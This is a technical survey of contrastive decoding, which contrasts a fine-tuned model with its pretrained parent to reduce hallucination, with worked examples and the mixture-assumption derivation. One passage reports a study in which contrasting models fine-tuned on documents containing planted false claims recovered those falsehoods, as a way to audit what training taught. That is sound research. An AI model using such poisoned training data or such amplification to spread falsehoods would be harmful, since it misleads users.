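# Contrasting Fine-Tuned and Pretrained Model Predictions at Decoding Time to Reduce Hallucination

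## How a fine-tuned model is compared with its pretrained parent during generation

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually pretrain the model on a very large general collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of instructions, preferred answers or examples of a task. Several methods run the pretrained parent alongside the fine-tuned model while the fine-tuned model generates text. At each token, they compare the two models' predictions and push the output further in the direction that fine-tuning had already moved it.

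The comparison is meant to reduce hallucination, which is fluent text that is false or that the model's source material does not support. One argument for why it should work treats the fine-tuned model's output as a mixture of the pretrained model and an ideal model, so subtracting the pretrained part should leave the ideal one. The calculation is the same whether or not that argument holds.

### Next-token predictions and what fine-tuning changes

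At each step the network takes in the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(x) = exp(z_x) / Σ_y exp(z_y)

Here z_x is the logit of token x, and the result is the next-token distribution. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change this distribution, because the constant cancels in the division.

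A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token and tends to produce repetition, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities and occasionally picks a poor token. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual adjustments to sampling, which are a temperature that sharpens or flattens the distribution and truncation to either the k most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p (top-p). With either decoding rule, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so every later prediction depends on that token.

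Fine-tuning changes the network's weights and therefore its logits. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network keeps most of its linguistic knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours because the new dataset is small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common variant that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter, so switching the adapter off restores the parent model exactly.

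Hallucinations divide into two kinds, and a method can reduce one while increasing the other. A factual error, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls a factuality hallucination, contradicts real-world facts. A faithfulness error departs from the material the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. An answer can contain one kind of error without the other. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. An answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while one that gives a newer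 name may be correct even though the passage doesn't support it.

### One decoding step

Write p_ft for the fine-tuned model's next-token distribution and p_ref for that of the pretrained model. The contrast gives each candidate token the score

(1 + alpha) log p_ft − alpha log p_ref

where alpha, the contrast strength, is a number that the user sets. At alpha = 0 the score is the fine-tuned model's own log-probability. Exponentiating the score gives p_ft × (p_ft / p_ref)^alpha, which is perhaps easier to read: take the fine-tuned probability and multiply it by a power of the factor by which fine-tuning changed it. Programs often use logits in place of log-probabilities. For each model the two differ only by a constant, so the final distribution comes out the same.

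Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the answer so far reads "The capital is". The probabilities in this example are invented, and alpha is 1.

| Next token | p_ft | p_ref | p_ft / p_ref | p_ft × ratio | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 31.3% |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 59.4% |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 9.3% |
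| stray piece of code | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1.00 | removed |

Both models first process the same text, including the answer so far. The program then applies a plausibility cut-off, discarding every token whose fine-tuned probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the common setting of one tenth, the threshold here is 0.045, which excludes the piece of code. The program computes the scores of the remaining tokens, rescales them to sum to one, and chooses the next token. Greedy decoding with the contrast produces "Canberra" instead of the "Sydney" that the fine-tuned model alone would have produced.

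The program now appends "Canberra" to the text of both models, although the parent's top choice was "Sydney". *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation of this loop. Each model processes the prompt once and keeps its own store of intermediate results, then both receive the same new token at every step. The loop never revises earlier tokens, so once a wrong name is in the text, the contrast can only reweight what follows it. As Huang points out, the result may be a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

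The formula amplifies whatever change fine-tuning made, whether or not that change made the model more accurate. If the two columns of probabilities are swapped, so that fine-tuning has moved the model from Canberra towards Sydney, the same calculation raises "Sydney" from 60% to 76%. Brzozowski and colleagues saw this effect in real models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on documents full of false claims, such as an invented 12–0 committee vote in favour of a drug. (The parents in these tests were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison isolates only the last round of training.) They prompted the models with openings as uninformative as "The" and had a second model grade, from 1 to 5, how many of the planted details could be recovered from the output. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the average grade rose from 1.82 without the contrast to 3.49 at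 alpha = 1. They wanted to find out what a model had been taught, so they counted planted falsehoods in the output as a success, but a user who wants true answers would count them as a failure.

### Why the cut-off is needed

Without the cut-off, the piece of code in the table would have been chosen, because its score of 1.00 is higher than Canberra's 0.64. The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large without being meaningful. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the cut-off, reports a real example. In a context where "1961" and "Hawaii" were plausible continuations, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of about 3 in a billion under the favoured model and 8 in a hundred trillion under the subtracted one, yet it had the highest contrast of any token. Removing the cut-off reduced the method's score for resemblance to human text from 0.92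 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second reason for the cut-off is that a rule using only the difference between the two log-probabilities can rank an obviously correct token below bad ones. For example, "unicorn" is split into two tokens, and after "unic" both models give the ending a probability near 0.99, so the difference is close to zero. The cut-off solves this by leaving a single candidate whenever the favoured model is nearly certain. The problem is smaller with the (1 + alpha) weighting, because a token on which the models agree keeps its fine-tuned probability.

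The cut-off also removes correct tokens if the fine-tuned model gives them too little probability, and the contrast cannot bring them back. In tests by Brzozowski and colleagues, raising the cut-off fraction from one tenth to one half lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's scores to between 1.00 and 1.87 at every contrast strength. They attribute the drop to the stricter cut-off removing tokens that the model had learned in fine-tuning, so the contrast could not raise them. But a 1-billion-parameter model with a very high contrast strength of 10 scored lower with no cut-off (2.78) than with the usual one tenth (4.49). The cut-off changes the output even at alpha = 0, so if an experiment adds the cut-off and the subtraction together, the whole result cannot be attributed to the subtraction.

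### Where the formula came from

This arithmetic was used against toxic text before it was used against hallucination. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used it to try to stop a pretrained model from producing toxic text without retraining that model. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert), then subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and added alpha times the difference to the untouched model's logits. With the large version of the pair, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%. They also tried using the untouched model as the expert, which gives (1 + alpha) times its logits minus alpha times the anti-expert's. This lowered the chance of toxicity to 19%, but perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from about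 25 to 52, compared with 32 when both tuned models were used. This version favours the pretrained model and subtracts a tuned one, the reverse of methods that subtract the pretrained parent.

Li and colleagues dropped the special training. Their method, contrastive decoding, takes the log-probabilities of a large off-the-shelf model and subtracts those of a small one from the same family, with no extra weight on the large model. They reasoned that large models also produce repetitive and incoherent text, but small models are more prone to it, so the subtraction should steer generation away from these failings. Human evaluators preferred the coherence of the resulting text 2.6 times as often as that of text from top-p sampling.

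*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) restores that weight. It multiplies the favoured logits by one plus the contrast strength, which keeps the overall scale of the scores roughly constant, so a user can set the contrast and the sampling temperature separately. As the strength grows without limit, the choice approaches the token with the highest ratio, which is the rule of Li and colleagues. (O'Brien and Lewis write beta for the contrast strength and alpha for the cut-off fraction, which can confuse readers who go back to the papers.) On a set of school mathematics problems, a 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.8% at a strength of 0.5, but fell to 44.6% at a strength of 1. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9%, so the contrast that improved reasoning did not reduce factual errors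 and may have added a few.

### What may be subtracted

The same formula works with any second distribution over the same vocabulary, and researchers have taken that distribution from four different sources: a smaller model, the same model with degraded input, an earlier layer of the same model, and the pretrained parent. Huang writes in his review of the field that a contrastive decoder's behaviour depends on what differs between the two passes. This report covers subtracting the pretrained parent's distribution, and findings about the other three sources apply only partly.

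A smaller model is subtracted because it is weaker at nearly everything, but it has to be weak to the right degree. O'Brien and Lewis found that subtracting a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model from their 65-billion-parameter one lowered the mathematics score slightly, to 49.9%, while subtracting the same small model taken a tenth of the way through its training raised the score to 57.0%. This result is discouraging for subtracting a pretrained parent, which is fully trained and as large as the fine-tuned model, though the analogy is loose because the models in that experiment did not differ by fine-tuning.

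Some methods run the same weights twice, once with the normal input and once with a degraded one, and contrast the two predictions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without a document and subtract the second prediction from the first. In their example, a model given a text that lists Argentina's three football World Cup wins still answers "Two", partly because its training data are out of date. On questions whose documents had been altered to contradict the usual answer, the method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. It is designed to reduce faithfulness errors, so if the document contains a wrong date, it pushes the model towards that date. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, apply the same idea to images,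 subtracting the prediction the model makes when given a noisy copy of the image. As noise is added to a picture of a black banana, the model shifts probability towards "yellow", and the subtraction counteracts that tendency.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compares layers within one model, using one input. It computes a next-token distribution from an earlier layer and subtracts it from the final layer's distribution. At each token, it chooses the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. In the paper's example, "Seattle" keeps a similar probability through the layers, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later ones, so the difference favours "Olympia".

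The pretrained parent is the same size as the model it is subtracted from and receives the same input. In *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding*, Heisler, Sadri and colleagues (2025) favour the predictions of the model with its LoRA adapter and subtract those of the same model without it, on the view that the parent's generic tendencies interfere with what the adapter has learned. They put the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 14.3 gigabytes, compared with 28 for two complete models. Running a complete parent alongside the fine-tuned model roughly doubles the computation, whereas a small amateur model added only about 3% to that of the 65-billion-parameter model in O'Brien and Lewis's experiments.

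All four choices use the same arithmetic, need a cut-off and are sensitive to alpha, but the reason to expect fewer errors differs. A prediction from a noisy image or a much smaller model is worse by design, so it is reasonable to expect that moving away from it will help. A pretrained parent has not been deliberately weakened, and it may answer a given factual question correctly where the fine-tuned model is wrong. The contrast also amplifies all the changes made by fine-tuning together, which can include new facts, a new tone, a fixed answer format or a habit of refusing.

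## The mixture assumption and the formulas it yields

Amplifying everything that fine-tuning changed should reduce errors if the change went in the right direction but stopped too soon. The mixture assumption states this condition precisely. It supposes that fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way toward an ideal model p*, so the fine-tuned model p_ft is a blend of p* and the pretrained parent p_ref. The mixing weight lambda is the parent's share of the blend. p* can't be observed, but a decoder has both p_ft and p_ref at every token, so anyone who knew lambda and the blending rule could solve for p*.

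The rule could be an average of probabilities or an average of log-probabilities, and the two give different formulas.

### Two ways of averaging

An arithmetic mixture averages the probabilities themselves:

p_ft = (1 − lambda) p* + lambda p_ref

One can picture a weighted coin toss before each token. With probability lambda the parent picks the token, and otherwise the ideal model does. Taking away the parent's part and dividing by what is left gives

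p* = (p_ft − lambda p_ref) / (1 − lambda)

which already sums to one.

A geometric mixture averages the log-probabilities and then rescales:

log p_ft = (1 − lambda) log p* + lambda log p_ref − log Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for p* gives

log p* = [1 / (1 − lambda)] log p_ft − [lambda / (1 − lambda)] log p_ref + constant

Setting alpha = lambda / (1 − lambda) makes the first coefficient 1 + alpha. The right-hand side is then the contrast formula, (1 + alpha) log p_ft − alpha log p_ref, plus a constant that cancels in the softmax. O'Brien and Lewis use the 1 + alpha coefficient to keep the scale of the scores steady, but under the mixture assumption it follows from the algebra. Each value of alpha therefore corresponds to an assumed share of the parent left in the fine-tuned model: a third for alpha = 0.5, half for alpha = 1, and nine tenths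 for alpha = 9.

The verbal argument, that subtracting the pretrained part leaves the ideal part, fits the arithmetic form more naturally. Contrastive decoders compute the geometric one.

The two forms also describe different kinds of half-trained model. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places both averages in one family, according to how each combines conflicting probabilities from its components. The arithmetic mixture gives some probability to any token that either component might produce, while the geometric mixture gives none to a token that either component would never produce. So under the arithmetic mixture, the fine-tuned model can still produce a falsehood that the ideal model never would, because the parent gives it some probability. Under the geometric mixture, the parent can only raise the probability of falsehoods that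 the ideal model could already produce, so "ideal" has to mean "wrong less often" and not "never wrong".

### A worked example

Take four tokens and let lambda be 1/3, so that alpha is 0.5.

| Token | p_ft | p_ref | p_ft / p_ref | p*, arithmetic | p*, geometric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
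| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

For token A, the arithmetic form subtracts a third of 0.20 from 0.50, leaving 0.433, and divides by two thirds to get 0.65. The geometric form multiplies 0.50 by the square root of 2.5 to get 0.79. The four geometric scores sum to 1.20, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.66. Tokens C and D, on which the models agree, keep their probabilities under the arithmetic form but lose a little under the geometric form because of the rescaling.

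The answers are close here because no ratio is extreme. In both forms, the factor applied to p_ft depends only on the ratio r = p_ft / p_ref. It is (1 + alpha) − alpha / r in the arithmetic form and r^alpha, before rescaling, in the geometric one. The two factors are equal at r = 1 and have the same slope there. Further out they separate:

| Ratio r | Arithmetic factor (alpha = 0.5) | Geometric factor before rescaling |
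| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −3.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.495 | 10 |

The last row shows a rare token with p_ft = 0.001 and p_ref = 0.00001. The geometric form raises its score tenfold, to 0.01. The arithmetic form raises it about one and a half times, to 0.0015, and could not raise it much further however small p_ref became. If the parent contributed nothing to a token, all of the token's probability came from the ideal model, whose probability the mixture multiplies by 1 − lambda, so the arithmetic form can raise a score by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − lambda).

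This explains why the capital-of-Australia example needed a plausibility cut-off to exclude the stray piece of code. Applied to the same numbers, the arithmetic form with lambda = 1/2, which matches the example's alpha of 1, gives "Canberra" 0.55, "Sydney" 0.30 and the code 0.002, so it picks the right token without a cut-off.

The arithmetic form has a different problem, shown in the first row. It returns a negative number when fine-tuning has cut a token's probability to less than lambda times its old value. A program can replace negative values with zero and rescale, but a negative value means that the mixture assumption, with that lambda, is false for that prediction.

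Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, encountered the rare-token problem in the version that subtracts a small model from a large one. They show that this version extrapolates to a huge hypothetical model, provided that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. If the small model's logits are divided by a temperature T, the large model is a geometric mixture of the small one and the huge one, and lambda is 1/T. For one of their pairs, with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, T = 2 would imply a huge model of about 680 billion parameters.

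Extrapolating logits along a straight line can overshoot. One paper illustrates this with a question whose clues point to bees. Both models predict the obvious answer, but the large model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates". That word is so rare that the small model's logit for it is very low, so the extrapolation ranks it first. The paper notes that the cut-off reduces this problem without solving it. Its method therefore extrapolates probabilities instead of logits, and uses several model sizes to see where each word's probability is levelling off as size increases.

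They warn that if the two models learned from different text, the subtraction also reverses tendencies that come from the subtracted model's data, including true ones. This matters more when the subtracted model is a pretrained parent than when it is a small model, because a fine-tuned model and its parent have always learned from different text.

### Who has made the assumption

The contrast formula recovers an ideal model only if we assume the geometric form of the mixture, but the published statements closest to that assumption are each about something slightly different.

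Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, state the geometric form explicitly for image generators fine-tuned on a handful of pictures. They assume the fine-tuned distribution is proportional to the pretrained one raised to the power lambda times a target distribution raised to the power 1 − lambda, and solve for the target by the same extrapolation. (Papers differ on which share they call lambda. Here it is always the pretrained model's.) Wu et al. expect lambda to shrink as training continues, so a model with more training needs a weaker contrast. Their target is the distribution of the fine-tuning pictures. For language, the corresponding p* would be a model that imitates the fine-tuning data perfectly, including its mistakes.

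In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply the mixture assumption to a language model's weights. They treat a model trained on human preferences as lying on the line between its starting point and a hypothetical better-aligned model. The better model's weights are then (1 + alpha) times the trained weights minus alpha times the original ones. The starting point was already instruction-tuned, so the subtracted weights are not strictly those of a pretrained model. Extrapolating weights matches extrapolating logits only when the changes are small. For ready-made models, they chose alpha from values between 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to a lambda between about 0.09 and 0.33.

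One of their experiments comes close to testing the premise. They trained several models from the same starting point on different fractions of the same preference data, then extrapolated each. If each model were a blend of the same starting model and the same ideal model, extrapolating by the right strength would produce the same model each time. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to its own.

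| Share of preference data | Before extrapolation | After extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 22.7% |
| 40% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

Every model improved, as expected if training had stopped short in a useful direction. But the final results differ by a factor of two, and the best one came from a fifth of the data. An automatic scorer picked the strength for each model on separate prompts, so poorly chosen strengths may account for part of the spread. Zheng and colleagues attribute the spread to the quality of the direction and warn that the method also amplifies accidental features of training, such as a tendency toward long answers. The results also reflect judges' preferences, which are not the same as factual accuracy.

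There is also some evidence for linearity in logits. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which training on preferences or rewards moved the logits approximately linearly, so that extrapolating them approximated a model with more training. If this holds, the geometric mixture also holds approximately, but p* is then the model that more of the same training would have produced, which is a more modest ideal than a truthful model.

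Developers sometimes create the mixture on purpose. The method in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) repeatedly interpolates between the current model and a fixed fine-tuned one to set an intermediate target. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such step, so it doesn't guarantee a mixture.

*Get more for less* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2024) comes close to stating the arithmetic form. It argues that light fine-tuning moves the model towards one that would fit a weighted combination of the pretraining and fine-tuning data, rather than the fine-tuning data alone. Light fine-tuning here means one or a few passes over a dataset far smaller than the pretraining data. The mixture is arithmetic, but it combines datasets rather than next-token predictions, and its p* is again a model of the fine-tuning data.

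If the result applies literally, lambda is large. Kang and colleagues expect the fine-tuning share to be small in many cases, and a share of one tenth would mean lambda = 0.9 and alpha = 9. Zheng and colleagues used strengths of at most 0.5. Either the strengths in use remove only a small part of the parent, or the effective-data argument doesn't describe the models people contrast, many of which have had much heavier training.

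*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats each next-token prediction as an arithmetic mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one. The training loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that then occurs, so the model learns to give every word a little. Truncation works as a remedy because the nearly uniform component is spread so thinly. If a uniform component has a share of 0.2 and the vocabulary holds 50,000 words, each word receives only 0.000004 from it, so a low threshold removes nearly all the words that owe their probability to that component. A pretrained parent, by contrast, puts most of its probability on the same few plausible tokens as the fine-tuned model, so no threshold can separate its contribution from the rest.

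### What the two models' predictions leave open about lambda

The worked example simply took lambda to be one third. Since no probability can be negative, lambda times p_ref cannot exceed p_ft for any token, and lambda is therefore at most the smallest ratio p_ft / p_ref. In the example that is 0.5, for token B. Every value from 0 to 0.5 reproduces the fine-tuned distribution perfectly:

| lambda | Implied p* for A, B, C, D |
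| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.65, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.80, 0, 0.15, 0.05 |

The first row assumes that nothing of the pretrained model is left to remove, and we cannot refute this assumption from the two distributions.

Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes it for one known component and one unknown one. If a given weight on the known component fits the data, so does any smaller weight, because we can count part of the known component as part of the unknown one. The data determine only the largest possible weight, which is the smallest-ratio bound.

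An older paper, *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (Patra and Sen, 2012), illustrates the problem with an example from astronomy. Stars of the Milky Way stand in front of a distant galaxy and contaminate observations of it. Physical models give the distribution of the foreground stars, and the astronomer wants the distribution of the galaxy's stars. Even when the galaxy's share of the observations is known, subtracting the foreground distribution from a finite sample may not give a valid distribution, so Patra and Sen use the nearest valid one. When the share is unknown, they estimate the smallest share that the data allow instead of the true one. A decoder computes both distributions exactly and so has no sampling error, but that doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the share, which would remain even with unlimited data.

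The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which means that the unknown component contains none of the known one. For a language model, this requires at least one token that the parent might produce and the ideal model never would. If there is such a token, the bound equals the true value of lambda; otherwise it is too high. In the example, if lambda is really 1/3, the ideal model gives token B a quarter of the parent's probability (0.15 against 0.60), so the bound is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.5.

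Irreducibility is implausible for single tokens. An answer about Australia's capital can begin with "Sydney" and still be true, for example if it explains that people often mistake Sydney for the capital. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) note in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that the condition generally can't be verified from the mixtures alone (here, the models' predictions), because it concerns a leftover component and a true proportion that nobody observes.

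The problem is worse with a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, where the smallest ratio may well belong to a token that neither model would ever choose. If the parent assigns such a token a probability of one in a million and the fine-tuned model assigns it one in a billion, the bound for the whole prediction falls to 0.001. Applied strictly, the arithmetic form then allows almost no subtraction.

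Outside information could settle the question. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is enough to know what fraction of a single outcome's probability came from the known component. For example, if two thirds of token B's 0.30 came from the parent, lambda would be 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3. In gamma-ray measurement, one of their applications, specialists can get a bound of this sort from what they know about background radiation. It is not obvious what information would provide such a bound for a language model.

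Kanamori and colleagues use several mixtures of the same components in different proportions. Checkpoints from different stages of fine-tuning might serve as such mixtures. If each checkpoint were an arithmetic mixture of the same p* and p_ref, its token-by-token differences from p_ref would be proportional to those of every other checkpoint. Checking this could show that the assumption is false. Even if the differences were proportional, lambda would still be unknown, because p* could lie anywhere beyond the checkpoints on the line that runs from p_ref through them. Kanamori and colleagues find the end points using statistical independence between two measured variables, but a next-token prediction has only one variable.

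The geometric form yields a valid p* for every lambda from 0 up to, but not including, 1. As lambda approaches 1, the implied ideal model puts all its probability on the token with the highest ratio. In practice, users choose alpha by trying several values on a benchmark and keeping the one that performs best, so the chosen value is a poor estimate of how much pretraining remains in the model.

### Mixing whole texts instead of tokens

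The coin toss could also happen once per answer. Kang and colleagues' mixture is of this kind, because a training example is a whole text. Each complete answer then comes either from the ideal model or from the parent, and the words written so far are evidence about which of them is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prefix s the weight becomes lambda_s, where

lambda_s / (1 − lambda_s) = [lambda / (1 − lambda)] × p_ref(s) / p*(s)

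If lambda starts at 0.2, the odds are one to four. If each of the next ten tokens is twice as likely under the ideal model as under the parent, the odds shrink by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and lambda falls to about 0.0002. The value of alpha that matches lambda equals these odds, so a fixed alpha of 0.25 would be right for the first token but about a thousand times too large by the eleventh.

Suppose instead that each of the ten tokens is twice as likely under the parent. Lambda rises to 0.996, and the fine-tuned model's predictions become almost identical to the parent's. Recovering p* then means multiplying the tiny difference between them by about 257, which also multiplies any error in either model. If hallucinations do come from the parent, this happens when an answer has begun to hallucinate, so the subtraction is least reliable for the answers that most need correcting.

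*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) also relies on the same shift in weights. A central lemma in the paper is that when a model is a mixture of two components, a prompt that is much more likely under one of them shifts the model's continuation towards that component.

Letting the weight depend on context is also a long-standing practice in language modelling. Neubig and Dyer (2016), in *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models*, mixed simple models based on counts of word sequences and used a neural network to set the weights from features of the context. With the component models unchanged, this lowered perplexity on a standard news corpus to 144.4, from 220.5 with conventional rules for the weights. With better component models, perplexity fell much less, from 140.8 to 136.8. Contrastive decoders that use one alpha throughout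 do not adjust the weight to the context.

A decoder could in principle track the weight, because the formula simplifies to lambda_s = lambda × p_ref(s) / p_ft(s), and the decoder computes both probabilities anyway. But the smallest-ratio bound is even stricter for the text-level form than for the token-level form, because it now covers every possible text. If the fine-tuned model gives each token in a 1,000-token passage in the style of an ordinary web page just 1% less probability than the parent does, the ratio for the passage is 0.99^1000, about 0.00004, and lambda can't be larger than that. A chat model almost certainly differs from its parent by more than this on such text, so it cannot literally be a text-level arithmetic mixture with any sizeable share of the parent.

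The geometric form also changes its meaning when it applies to whole texts. In a small experiment with GPT-2, Chan and colleagues looked for completions that suit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 and scored each in two ways. The first method multiplies the two next-token distributions and rescales at every step, as a decoder would. The second multiplies the probabilities of the complete strings. The step-by-step method overrated "a great guy", because "a" is a plausible first word after either prompt, and underrated "Carl Sagan". They also scored the same completions under a single prompt asking for a favourite "physicist and author". The whole-string scores correlated with these single-prompt scores at 0.958, and the step-by-step scores at 0.090.

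Contrastive decoding divides probabilities where the earlier work multiplied them, so that work's figures don't apply here. The underlying cause still applies, because a contrastive decoder also rescales probabilities at each token without accounting for the text that could follow. Even if whole answers followed an exact geometric mixture, choosing tokens by the contrast formula would not generally sample from the ideal model.

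### Conditioning the noise away

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, also start from a mixture of wanted and unwanted text but subtract nothing. They study MAP decoding, the search for the single most probable complete output, which has a reputation for returning very poor text. They argue that even a perfectly trained model would behave this way if its training data contained a little noise, whereas many researchers had blamed the models.

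Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and each training example is replaced, with probability ε, by one of 10 equally likely bad outputs. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the good translations remain the most probable as long as ε is below 1/3. A scientific abstract might have 2^100 equally good versions, each so improbable that the bad outputs become the most probable once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10^−30. With ε just above that threshold, sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad output, but an exact search for the most probable output would always return one.

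Other noise has the reverse effect, spoiling samples but not the most probable output. If every word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error, a sampled story contains ten errors on average and is clean about three times in 100,000. (The paper gives 10^−100, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) The most probable story is still free of errors. The bad translations are a text-level mixture, in which some items are pure noise, while the misspellings are a token-level mixture, in which every item may be slightly corrupted. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also draws this distinction. The value of removing the parent's share therefore depends on the decoding rule. In the four-token example, the arithmetic form halves the chance of B from 0.30 to 0.15, but this affects only sampling, because greedy decoding picks A with or without the subtraction.

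Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable outputs of real models. The most probable output was empty for 57.7% of the sentences they gave to a Chinese–English translation model, and for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions given to LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model. Two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA had lower rates, 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the drop to fine-tuning data that always contain a full response. Empty output is thus at least one fault of the pretrained model that fine-tuning reduced but did not eliminate, as the mixture assumption requires. Fine-tuning apparently also introduced a fault, since Alpaca's most probable output for 46 of the instructions was a placeholder meaning "no output".

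Their remedy is to search only among outputs with a chosen property. To avoid empty translations, they set a length of up to 12 tokens and searched for the most probable translation of exactly that length. These translations were nearly always fluent and faithful to the source when the length was sufficient for a full sentence. Exact search required too much computation for longer texts and for LLaMA's other faults, so in those cases they used a classifier to guide an approximate search.

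Conditioning of this kind sets the probability of unwanted texts to zero and scales up all the others equally, so their order doesn't change. It needs a classifier to identify the unwanted texts, but no lambda and no model of the noise. If no text could come from both the clean part and the noise, the result is exactly p*. The contrast needs no classifier, but it depends on lambda and reweights good answers along with bad ones. For hallucination, the need for a classifier is a serious obstacle, because false answers are not easy to recognise the way empty ones are, and a program that could reliably tell true answers from false ones would already solve most of the problem.

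The parent can be more accurate than the fine-tuned model. Under a text-level arithmetic mixture, error rates mix in the same proportions as the texts. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers 30% of a set of questions wrongly, the parent answers 20% wrongly, and the parent's weight lambda is 1/3. The implied error rate of p* is then (0.30 − 0.20/3) / (2/3), or 35%, so the subtraction recovers an "ideal" model that is worse than both real ones. Unless the contrast can be justified without the mixture assumption, it should reduce factual errors only where the parent makes more of them than the fine-tuned model, and only training experiments can show where that is.

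## Other derivations of the same formula

One can also derive the contrast formula without assuming a mixture, starting from the penalty that developers use in preference training, a straight line through two models' logits, or the assumption that two models make similar errors. The subtraction has a different target in each derivation, so the expected failures also differ.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

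Developers who train a model on human preferences usually score its answers with a reward and penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. For a given prompt, training looks for the distribution over complete answers y that maximises

average reward r(y) − beta × KL(p_ft ‖ p_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p_ft / p_ref) over the fine-tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and beta sets the price of disagreement. To find the maximum, define a candidate distribution

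q(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting q into the objective turns it into beta log Z − beta × KL(p_ft ‖ q). Only the second part depends on p_ft, and it is best when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is p_ft = q. Taking logarithms,

log p_ft = log p_ref + r / beta − log Z

The difference between the two models' log-probabilities is therefore the reward divided by beta, apart from a constant. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to imitate a penalty other than the one applied in training. Putting the last equation into the contrast formula gives

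(1 + alpha) log p_ft − alpha log p_ref = log p_ref + (1 + alpha) r / beta + constant

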